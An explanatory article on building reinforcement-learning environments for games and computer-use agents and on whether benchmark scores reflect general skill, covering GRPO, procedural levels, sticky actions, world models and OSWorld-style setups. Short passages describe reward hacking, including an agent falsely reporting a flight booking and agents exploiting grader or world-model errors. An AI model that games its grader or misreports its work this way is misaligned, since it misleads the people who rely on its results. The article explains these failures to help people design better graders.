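# Designing reinforcement-learning environments for games and computer use, and testing whether benchmark scores reflect general skill

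## What a training environment is and what general skill would mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical score for the result. Training then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. For most of its history, reinforcement learning used board games, video games and physics simulators as environments, and each agent was a neural network trained only on its own game or simulator. Companies now apply it to large language models, which can read, write and program before this training begins.

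Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment startups for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They trace the current wave of training environments to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since added office work such as filing reports and updating customer records. The same article cites a September 2025 press report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. A model can score very highly in the environments it trained in and still do badly in a new one, so people who build environments also have to consider how to interpret the scores.

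### The loop

In TextCraft, a text game based on Minecraft's crafting system, an agent has to make an item, such as a stick, from raw materials. In a clone of Excel, built so that its designers can set, inspect and reset its contents, the agent has to build a pivot table showing revenue by region from a sheet of raw data.

Both tasks use the same loop. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, which changes the state of the world and produces a new observation. In the crafting game, the agent might fetch a log, turn it into planks and turn the planks into sticks, reading a line of text after each command. If it tries to make the sticks before it has planks, the command fails, the inventory doesn't change, and the error message is the next observation. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it made the item or 0 if it ran out of turns.

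State and observation need separate names because the agent may see only part of the state. In the spreadsheet example, the state is the whole workbook, including every cell, the current selection and any open menu. The observation may be one screenshot with most of the data out of view, so the agent has to scroll and remember what it saw. Its actions are clicks and keystrokes, and at the end a program compares the finished table with a reference solution.

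*OpenAI Gym* (2016), a paper describing a widely used software library, reduced this loop to two functions. The "reset" function puts the environment in a starting state and returns the first observation. The "step" function takes an action and returns the next observation, a reward and a flag for whether the run is over. A complete run is called an attempt, or rollout.

Much of the earlier training of language models on human preferences was a limited version of the same thing. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes it as a decision problem with a single step, in which the model gets one prompt, gives one response and receives one reward. In a multi-step problem, an early action changes what the model sees afterwards. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong column of a spreadsheet in step two has to work with the altered spreadsheet in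 step three.

### Environment, task, grader and harness

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes an environment from a task. An environment has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A task sets a goal in that environment by adding a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a rule for when the run ends and a discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. The Excel clone is one environment, and the pivot table is one of perhaps hundreds of tasks it can host.

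In practice, a task for a language model consists of a starting state, an instruction and a grader, the program or model that turns an attempt into a reward. NovaSky, the group behind the training library SkyRL, shows that a task can be stored as a small folder: a text file for the instruction, a recipe for building the software container, and a test script that writes the reward. A grader that checks only what the agent says can reward a failure. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Agents find and exploit such gaps, which is known as reward hacking.

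The harness is the software around the model that passes on observations, manages memory and carries out actions. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes Harbor, a framework in which developers can run the same tasks with different harnesses. A score measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic points out. The same model may pass more tasks with a better memory manager, without having learned anything.

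The terms "environment" and "task" have no standard definitions. In classic reinforcement learning, "environment" usually means the whole setup, including the reward function, and a "task" is just a particular starting state. In *The Training Grounds*, a practitioner's guide to environments for language models, Lee (2026) also counts the harness as part of the environment. Barber and Denain found that a coding environment often holds a single task, because a code repository is easy to set up. Training on a thousand environments could therefore mean training on a thousand different applications or on a thousand bugs in similar repositories, which would be much less varied.

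### How scored attempts change a model

A language model assigns a probability to each action it might take next. The simplest training rule raises the log-probability of every action in an attempt in proportion to the attempt's reward. On average, this increases the expected reward, but individual updates are noisy. A raw reward is also hard to interpret, since a reward of 1 on a task the model always passes gives no new information.

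*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a fix called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the method scores each one against the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at the pivot table and the grader accepts 2. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The squared deviations from that mean add up to 1.5; dividing by 8 gives a variance of 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Each success gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Dividing by 8 is the convention in, for instance, *Dr. MAS* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents. Software that divides by 7 gets +1.62 and −0.54,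 and nothing important changes.)

Training then raises the probability of actions in successful attempts and lowers the probability of actions in failed ones. Every action in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage, so a pointless click on the way to a correct pivot table gets +1.73, and a sensible opening move in a failed attempt gets −0.58. Useful actions gain probability relative to pointless ones only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the successful ones. The method also limits how much a single update can change the model. In the version *ReMaRL* (2026) describes, an action gets no extra credit once its probability has moved outside a narrow band around its old value, and a penalty can keep the model close to a fixed reference copy.

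If all 8 attempts succeed, or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rarer successes larger advantages. A single success in 8 gets about +2.65, while each of 2 successes gets +1.73. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, for large groups, a small improvement on a task with pass rate p gets a weight of 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 7 at 2%. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which would leave advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the pivot-table case.

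This procedure works only on attempts the model already makes, which raises the question of what it adds to the model. In the experiments in *DeepSeekMath*, training improved the accuracy of the majority vote among several answers to a mathematics problem, but not the chance that at least one of them was right. *DeepSeekMath* concludes that training made the model pick its correct answers more reliably without adding to its fundamental abilities. This is weak evidence about agents, because the model was small and was tested in 2024 on two sets of mathematics problems with no environment to explore. But it does show that a pass rate can rise for more than one reason.

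### One environment, three uses

A finished environment can be used in several ways. A laboratory can use the rewards to update a model, which is reinforcement learning. It can also use the environment as a benchmark by running the attempts without updating the model and publishing the pass rate. Or it can keep the attempts that the grader accepted and train a model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a recipe that combines the two training methods, with reinforcement learning followed by fine-tuning on filtered outputs and then more reinforcement learning.

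Imitation needs only one good attempt, whereas GRPO needs several that differ in quality. But imitation drops failed attempts, so nothing trains the model to avoid them. Environments are used mainly for training, by a wide margin. One startup employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to 1.

An environment built for one purpose can end up being used for another. Harbor's *Motivation* says that people unexpectedly used Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for reinforcement learning and for generating fine-tuning examples. Harbor was built to support these uses. Terminal-Bench (2025) announced it, alongside a harder version of the benchmark, as a package for both evaluating and improving agents.

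This makes published scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model passes 90% of the tasks in an Excel-clone benchmark. Its developers may have trained it on those same tasks (contamination), on other tasks in the same clone, on a rival company's clone with the same menus, or on no spreadsheets at all. The 90% means something different in each case, and outsiders often can't find out which case applies. Even the companies that sell environments don't always know how customers use them. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers use them to get example solutions and how much for reinforcement learning.

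### A ladder of generality

A score is easier to interpret if we know how much the test differed from the training. That difference can increase in roughly five steps.

| What is new at the test | After training on the crafting game | After training on the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| The task | A different item, about as hard to make | Revenue by product instead of by region |
| The difficulty | An item that needs many intermediate items | Several linked sheets with errors to clean up first |
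| The environment | Another text game with its own rules | A clone of an accounting program |
| The interface | The crafting game through screenshots and a mouse | The same workbook through code instead of clicks |
| The domain | Handling a customer's refund | Fixing a bug in a code repository |

The order is rough. Under a strict reading of Luo and colleagues, a new set of actions already makes a new environment, so the third and fourth rows overlap. They are separate here because an agent can fail to understand the rules, or understand them but use the controls badly. Real environments tend to differ in several of these ways at once, and then we can't tell from a drop in the score which difference caused it.

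Most tests fall near the top of the table. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* that researchers usually train and test language-model agents in the same environment, often on closely overlapping tasks. In their experiments, which covered five environments including TextCraft, training carried over well to easier or harder tasks in the same environment but less well to unfamiliar environments. A score on a test in the first row is therefore poor evidence of how an agent would perform on one in the third.

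### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The ladder measures how far a skill generalizes, but not how efficiently the system acquired it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, separates skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Measuring that efficiency requires accounting for the system's priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience (the practice it has had) and how much the tests differ from that practice. If two agents start with the same knowledge, and one needs 50,000 attempts to become reliable at pivot tables while the other needs 50, they end up equally skilled, but the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

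Chollet argues that developers can give a program skill at a task by supplying enough practice data. For example, a program could store every game situation it has seen along with a good action, and handle a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited practice data, this lookup table could master any video game, but it would be useless at anything else. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

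He is correspondingly strict about what counts as generalization. Success on unseen levels of a familiar game shows only "local" generalization, because the levels come from a known distribution and developers with access to the level generator can produce as many practice levels as they like. "Broad" generalization means handling situations the developers could not have foreseen, across a whole field of activity. "Extreme" generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The developers' knowledge matters as much as the system's, because developers who have seen the test can build the answers into the system.

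The definition has limits, some of which Chollet concedes. He does not claim it is the only correct definition, and he accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. A firm that only wants a model to make pivot tables, for example, has no reason to care how many attempts the training took. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. The definition is also hard to apply to language models in practice, because they have been trained on so much text before their first attempt in an environment that neither their priors nor their experience is easy to count. This is one reason researchers still dispute how general current models are.

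Even so, the distinction matters because a pass rate doesn't show how much of a model's strong performance in a crafting game or a spreadsheet clone came from its developers training it on similar tasks, or how much would carry over to an environment that neither they nor the model had seen.

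## Building a game environment

The designer of a game environment chooses what the agent sees, what it can do, how long an attempt lasts, how much of the game is random and where the levels come from. A bad choice can stop the agent from learning, or let it score highly without learning to play. Older game environments provide examples of both.

### What the agent sees and does

An environment can present a game to the agent as an image, as text or as a symbolic state, which is a list of facts such as the position of every object. A symbolic state is unambiguous and takes little compute to process, but the designer has to choose which facts to include, and that choice solves part of the problem for the agent. Text suits language models, which can already read it, though it's a clumsy way to describe a fast-moving game. Images work for any game with a screen, so one agent can play many games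 through the same interface. However, the agent has to learn to recognize objects before it can learn what to do about them.

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets programs play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, generally from the video alone. A single frame can leave out information the agent needs, such as which way a ball is moving. The usual remedy is to show the agent the last few frames together, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes.

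CoinRun, a platform game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, handled speed differently. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed the character's velocity as two small squares in a corner of each image. Agents learned fastest this way. Agents that used stacked frames or a built-in memory instead could also learn, but they did worse on new levels. The version of CoinRun in the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 games, omits the squares, which makes the game significantly harder. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, even though a human player would hardly notice the difference.

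Designers can also hide information on purpose. In a maze game that Cobbe and colleagues tested alongside CoinRun, the agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it, so it has to remember where it has been. This suits a test of memory but not a test of other skills, because an agent that has those skills may still fail by forgetting.

A cheap way to find out how much an environment depends on its observations is to train an agent with the screen blanked out. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Procgen, did this for every game and used the blind agent's score as the zero point:

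normalized score = (score − blind agent's score) / (maximum score − blind agent's score)

In CoinRun, the maximum score is 10 and the blind agent averages 5, so it gets the coin about half the time, presumably by running and jumping to the right. An agent that averages 7.5 has a normalized score of 0.5, but its raw score would look much better than it is without the blind agent's score for comparison.

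The choice of actions involves a similar trade-off. With a short list of actions, an untrained agent acting at random has a fair chance of doing something useful. All the Procgen games share one list of 15 actions, so the same agent can play each of them, although some of the actions do nothing in some games. Robot simulators usually need continuous actions, such as the exact force on a joint, and Luo and colleagues point out that an agent then can't calculate and compare the values of every possible action. If one action combines several decisions, such as which piece to move and where to put it, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

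Many Atari agents use frame skipping, which repeats each chosen action for four or five frames. This speeds up the game and makes learning easier, but the agent can't react to anything that happens during those frames. If a skilled human can't finish a level using the agent's controls, the problem is the controls, and more training won't help.

### How long an attempt lasts

An attempt at CoinRun ends when the character dies, gets the coin or has used 1,000 time steps. A near-perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level, so the limit leaves plenty of slack. A limit of 300 would have made the longest levels impossible and capped the pass rate however long the agent trained. A limit of 100,000 would have wasted computing time on agents stuck behind an obstacle. Long attempts also give agents more time to collect small rewards in a loop without finishing the game, which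 Machado and colleagues say happens in some Atari games.

The length also has to fit the discount factor, which reduces the reward's value for every step before it arrives. CoinRun's agents trained with a factor of 0.999, so a coin 500 steps away was worth 0.999^500, or about 61% of its full value. With a factor of 0.99, it would have been worth 0.7%, and the agent would have had almost no incentive to cross a long level.

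In many Atari games the player has several lives. DQN, the first program to reach human-level play in a large fraction of these games, ended each training attempt at the first lost life, which may teach an agent to avoid dying. Later work found that this can lower scores, and Machado and colleagues recommend ending an attempt only when the game is over. They also recommend measuring practice in frames instead of attempts. A skilled agent survives longer, so it gets more practice in 1,000 attempts than a less skilled one, which exaggerates the difference between them. Agents usually train for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play.

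### Randomness and memorized action sequences

The original Atari console had no source of random numbers, and ALE was also deterministic at first. Almost every game started in the same state each time, and the same button presses always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence of presses and repeating it, without looking at the screen.

Some of ALE's developers wrote a program called the Brute that does this. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried, along with the rewards, as a branching tree. Because the game itself has no randomness, the Brute needs to try an action only once at a given point in the tree to know what it leads to. It follows the best branch it has found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an early comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

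Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions to counter memorization. At every time step, the environment has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. If a memorized sequence changes buttons 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can see that an action came late and adjust.

They then trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions. The scores are averages over the last 100 attempts:

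| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |

Without randomness, the Brute scores about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapse, while DQN's barely change.

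Other kinds of randomness are less effective or more disruptive. If the agent starts after a random pause, or from a random point in a human's game, the rest of the game is still deterministic, and programs like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones can kill it through no fault of its own. In Q\*bert, for example, one wrong hop can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can release the controls before it lands near the edge, so the old action is unlikely to last long enough to push it off.

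Sticky actions detect agents that ignore the screen, but they are much worse at detecting agents that recognize a level they have practised and repeat what worked there. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes. The highest possible reward was 2.1, and the best agents reached it on their training mazes whatever the size of the set. On unseen mazes of the simplest type, the best three image-processing networks averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. But when the agents were tested on their training mazes with sticky actions or random starting points, those that had failed on unseen mazes still scored well, so these tests did not detect their memorization.

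In another version, the researchers made each object in the training mazes good or bad by coin flip, so its appearance did not predict its value. An agent could succeed only by memorizing individual mazes. The networks still scored 2.1 on 100 training mazes and 2.0 on 1,000, but below zero on unseen mazes. An agent can therefore get a perfect training score without learning anything general, and the only reliable check is a separate set of test levels.

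### Generating levels

Hand-made games have too few levels to train agents that can play unfamiliar ones. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) describes agents that trained on a single level of a simple Zelda game. They came close to the maximum score on that level, but on other levels they often did worse than a player choosing actions at random. Training on four levels helped only slightly.

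Procedural generation replaces the level designer with a program that builds levels from random numbers. The maze game of Cobbe and colleagues uses Kruskal's algorithm. For example, on a 3-by-3 grid with cells numbered 1 to 9, row by row, the algorithm starts with 12 walls, one between every pair of neighbours.

1. Pick a seed, a number that fixes all the later random choices, and use it to shuffle the list of walls.
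2. Take the next wall on the list. If no open route joins the cells on either side, remove the wall. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat until the list is finished. The program will have removed exactly 8 walls.
4. Place the agent and the goal.
5. Check that the agent can reach the goal, and discard the level if it can't.

If the shuffled list begins with the walls 1–2, 4–5, 1–4 and 2–5, the program removes the first three but keeps 2–5, because a route already runs from 2 to 5 through 1 and 4. If it then removes 5–6, 3–6, 7–8, 8–9 and 5–8, all nine cells are connected, with exactly one route between any two.

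The agent starts in cell 1 and the goal is in cell 9, so the check spreads outwards from cell 1. Cells 2 and 4 are one move away, cell 5 is two, cells 6 and 8 are three, and cells 3, 7 and 9 are four, so the level can be solved in four moves. The designer can use that number to set the time limit or to throw out levels that are too easy.

This check can't fail on a plain maze, because Kruskal's algorithm always connects every cell. It becomes necessary once the level contains anything else. If there is a locked door between cells 5 and 8 and the key is in cell 7, the key is behind its own door, so the level can't be solved. If the key is in cell 3, the level can be solved in eight moves, four to fetch the key and four more to reach the goal. To tell these cases apart, the program has to search through combinations of position and inventory ("in cell 5 with the key") instead of positions alone.

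Exhaustive search is impractical in many action games, so designers rely on rules that usually prevent impossible levels. In Procgen's Jumper, for example, two obstacles can't appear next to each other, because together they might block the way. Cobbe and colleagues don't guarantee that every Procgen level is solvable, but they believe over 99% of the levels in each game are. Impossible levels lower the highest possible score, and a language model training with GRPO would learn nothing from them.

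The designer can easily separate training from testing by using some seeds for one and the rest for the other. But different seeds can produce the same level. A 3-by-3 grid has only 192 possible mazes of this kind, compared with more than 557 million for a 5-by-5 grid. If the start and goal never move, an agent that trains on a few thousand seeds on the 3-by-3 grid will have seen nearly all the test levels.

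### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe and colleagues used generated levels to measure the generalization gap, the difference between an agent's scores on its training levels and on held-out levels, which it never trained on. They trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, and one on an unlimited supply, from which it played about 2 million different levels. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps and couldn't learn during the test. They repeated the experiment with mazes. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by agents with the stronger of their network designs.

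| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, unseen levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

In CoinRun, the gap shrinks from 33 percentage points at 100 levels to 2 at 4,000. In the mazes, which also require memory, it is still 12 points at 16,000 levels. Training scores alone would not show this, because the CoinRun agent with the largest gap has the highest training score.

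The number of levels needed also depends on the agent. A smaller, older network solved only 78% of unseen CoinRun levels after training on 4,000. For agents trained on 500 levels, adding noise by replacing some of their actions with random ones improved results on unseen levels more than standard techniques against overfitting did. In the maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues, however, random starts and sticky actions during training helped only a little. The games and the kinds of noise were different, so it's hard to say how far either result extends.

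Procgen extended the experiment to 16 games and to training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, enlarging it also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which lets agents pick up skills on the easy ones first. An experiment in eight of the games supports this explanation. Agents trained only on one level, chosen for its difficulty, scored zero after 200 million steps because they never came across a reward to learn from.

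Another of their experiments imitated an ordinary video game. Agents played the same levels in a fixed order and had to finish each one before moving on to the next. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Even a gap of zero shows only local generalization in Chollet's sense, since one generator makes all the levels. Training on a hundred thousand of them won't prepare an agent for a kind of obstacle that the generator never makes. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the Zelda researchers found that performance on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator made the training levels.

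### Generating tasks as well as levels

The goal in CoinRun is always to reach the coin, whereas XLand, a 3D environment that DeepMind introduced in 2021, varies the goals as well as the terrain. Each XLand goal consists of one or more conditions on how objects, players and floors relate to one another, such as the player being near a purple cube.

The number of tasks grows quickly. A toy version with 10 objects and two possible relations between any pair, "touching" and "more than five metres apart", has 45 pairs, 90 conditions and 4,005 possible goals that combine two conditions. The designer also needs a solvability check here, because 45 of these goals require the same two objects to be both touching and far apart. Grading is simple by comparison, because the simulator stores every object's position and the same program can test any combination of conditions.

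XLand's variety is limited because every task uses the same physics and the same set of objects and relations. An agent might master every combination and still be unable to play a game about trading or spelling.

### Worlds generated by learned models

A learned world model replaces the game's program with a neural network that predicts what happens next. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 takes a written description and generates a world frame by frame as the player moves through it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* explains that a designer can request a lava field or the streets of Venice without supplying 3D models or programming the physics. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports what it calls a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside Genie 3.

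The drawback is that the world doesn't reliably stay the same. In a programmed maze, a wall stays put because the program stores its position. Genie 3 generates each frame from up to a minute of earlier ones, so a door the agent passed several minutes ago may be gone when the agent returns. At launch, DeepMind claimed that worlds stayed consistent for "multiple minutes". TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* reports that Google said around a minute in a later talk.

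Its successor, Genie 4, appeared on October 27, 2026, and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express's *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Google's language model Gemini checks frames as Genie 4 generates them. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan on November 18. Genie 4 has sound, and its images are more realistic than Genie 3's, but TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* notes that details still drift and objects can abruptly change or vanish.

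A model can generate smooth video of a world that isn't stable. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends testing four properties separately: whether the picture is continuous from moment to moment, whether the layout stays the same wherever the camera points, whether objects keep their identity and attributes, and whether actions have consequences that follow consistent rules. For example, an agent that locks a chest, leaves the room and returns should find the same chest, still locked, but a model could get the chest wrong even if its video of the whole walk were flawless.

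This also makes scoring harder. In XLand, a grader can look up where the chest is. Genie 3 produces images, so a grader has to judge from those whether the agent succeeded. *SIMA 2* used a Gemini-based reward model to score attempts. Both the world model and the reward model can then introduce errors. The chest might open because the image drifted, and the reward model might give the agent credit for it. If this happens often enough, the agent learns to exploit errors that exist only in the generated world.

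Project Eden, a preview from the company VAST AI Research, keeps a structured record of the world separate from the network that draws it. In principle, graders could read exact information from that record. As of September 2026, no outside group had reproduced the project's results with agents.

*From Word to World* (2025) trained a language model to imitate several text environments, then checked whether action sequences that worked in the imitation also worked in the original. Consistency was 96% in ALFWorld, a set of household chores, and 91% and 92% in two other structured environments. It was typically below 80% in WebShop, a simulated online store, because the model had trouble predicting search results.

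*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a single language model to simulate seven categories of environment. Its developers can make the simulated environment misbehave on purpose to give agents practice with rare problems, and they report that agents trained this way did better than agents trained only in real environments. But a simulator's accuracy also depends on the agent using it. In *From Word to World*, consistency reliably exceeded 90% for strong agents but often fell below 70% for weaker ones, whose unhelpful actions led to situations that were rare in the model's training data. Agents take many such actions early in reinforcement learning, so the simulator may be least accurate when they are exploring the most.

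## Building a computer-use environment

A game usually comes with a score, a restart button and a short list of moves. A mail program has no score, so the designer of a computer-use environment has to write graders. The state is also much larger, because it includes every file, setting and open window on the machine, plus the data on the servers of any website the agent visits.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned ordinary desktop programs into an environment with 369 tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and managing email. Grading these tasks required 134 different functions. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the project. Each task took roughly one hour to set up the starting state and two to build the grader.

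### Live websites

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), whose *CUA-GYM* project trains agents on clones and desktop programs, consider real websites unsuitable for reinforcement learning, even though they are realistic and nobody has to build them. Because of logins, rate limits and data that can't be reproduced, developers can't load, inspect or reset a chosen state. This is a serious problem for methods like GRPO, which compare several attempts at the same task. If the first of eight agents books the last seat on a flight, the other seven no longer have the same task.

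Live sites cause trouble even in benchmarks, which need far fewer attempts than training. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data from the internet, according to Epoch AI. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that in the benchmark's first 15 months, some sites blocked agents as robots or showed them CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out. Speedtest.net also removed an export function that one task required, and booking tasks went out of date.

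These were among roughly 300 problems users reported, along with unclear instructions and faulty graders. About ten people spent two months fixing them. They replaced some websites, sent traffic through proxies and extended booking windows from four months to at least eight. After these fixes, XLANG Lab still warned on its *OSWorld* project page that a change of IP address could break the setup of eight Google Drive tasks.

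### Simplified pages, self-hosted sites and virtual machines

MiniWoB (2017) avoids these problems by using tiny web pages. Each page is 160 by 210 pixels and has a built-in reward for completing one short task, such as ticking the checkboxes named in the instruction. *SeeClick* (2024) describes around 100 of these tasks as templates that a random seed fills in, which allows up to billions of variants.

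A 2018 extension, MiniWoB++, made the tasks less predictable. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) describes a version of the checkbox task that gives synonyms of the labels instead of the labels themselves. But MiniWoB has no long tasks that span several pages, as *WebShop* (2022) points out, so an agent could master it and still be unable to return a product to an online shop.

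*WebArena* (2023) uses six full-sized websites that researchers run on their own machines: a forum, a shop, the shop's administration panel, a wiki, a map and a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) lists the software behind them, which includes MediaWiki and OpenStreetMap. Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that holds its code, database and other software. To reset a site, researchers delete the running copy and start a new one from the original image, which undoes any changes an agent made, such as rewriting a user's profile. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a tool that automates this reset.

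OSWorld runs a whole operating system in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can return to a saved snapshot. An agent can work across several programs without damaging the real machine. Many tasks start halfway through a job, with a document already open, because people often want help at that point. A separate snapshot for each task would take gigabytes, so OSWorld starts from a shared snapshot, downloads the task's files and runs commands to open and arrange the programs.

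Running virtual machines one after another is slow. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) runs many copies of Windows at once on Microsoft's cloud. XLANG Lab then ran up to 50 machines in parallel on Amazon's cloud, which cut an evaluation from over ten hours to minutes. Wang and colleagues use 2,000 machines for training.

A snapshot can restore the browser, but it can't unsend an email the agent has sent through a real website. Cloned websites solve this by putting the server under the designer's control too. Wang and colleagues, mostly using coding agents, built 94 clones of products for mail, team chat, accounting and other work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) also hosts its own versions of the websites that hold information needed for its tasks. Hugging Face's *Environments* catalogue offers a ready-made set with a calendar, a to-do list, a messenger and maps.

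| Option | How realistic it is | How to reset it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live websites | Fully | Usually impossible | Sites change, block agents and act on what they do |
| Simplified pages (MiniWoB) | Barely | Load a new page from a seed | No long tasks |
| Self-hosted sites (WebArena) | Very, for the software included | Restart the site from its image | Agents using the same copy share its data |
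| Virtual machines (OSWorld) | Very, for desktop programs | Restore a snapshot | Heavy to run, and outside websites don't reset |
| Clones | Depends on the builder | Send a request to the clone | Bugs and missing features |

Developers can combine these options. Wang and colleagues' training set covers both 16 desktop applications in virtual machines and the 94 clones.

### What the agent sees

An agent can observe software through screenshots, the page structure (DOM) or the accessibility tree. The DOM is the browser's internal list of everything on a web page. The accessibility tree is a similar list of buttons, text fields and labels that programs provide for tools such as screen readers, and it covers desktop software as well as web pages.

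Both lists can give exact names and positions, so the agent doesn't have to find a button in an image. But they can be enormous. Xie and colleagues found that OSWorld's raw accessibility trees contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read. They removed most elements and kept only the type, name, text, position and size of the rest. Some programs also provide poor trees or none. Screenshots don't require a tree, but the agent has to work out the coordinates of each click.

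In the original OSWorld tests, adding the accessibility tree to screenshots raised the pass rate of OpenAI's early vision model GPT-4V from 5.3% to 12.2%, but made almost no difference for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (5.4% without the tree, 5.1% with it). Current models can do well without the tree. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, lists an August 2026 score of 86.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without an accessibility tree or code. XLANG Lab changed many of the tasks between these tests, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

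Screenshots use a lot of tokens. In the training runs of Wang and colleagues, a 100-step attempt could reach about 200,000 tokens, but the model was limited to 144,000. Their software replaces older screenshots with a short placeholder and keeps the text of the agent's earlier actions. If a task depends on a number that appeared only in an early screenshot, the agent may need to write it down before the screenshot is replaced.

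### What the agent can do

Mouse and keyboard actions work in every program, but there are a lot of them. For MiniWoB, *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) divides the screen into a 32-by-32 grid and allows four types of action, which gives 4,096 possible actions. A standard 1920-by-1080 display has about 2.1 million pixels where the agent could click. An agent that began by clicking at random on such a display would almost never complete a task, so training usually starts with a model that can already use a screen.

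In OSWorld, the agent writes actions as short lines of Python, such as a click at (300, 540). It can also wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible. Earlier web environments left out actions such as right-clicking and holding Ctrl to select several items, so agents couldn't do tasks that required them.

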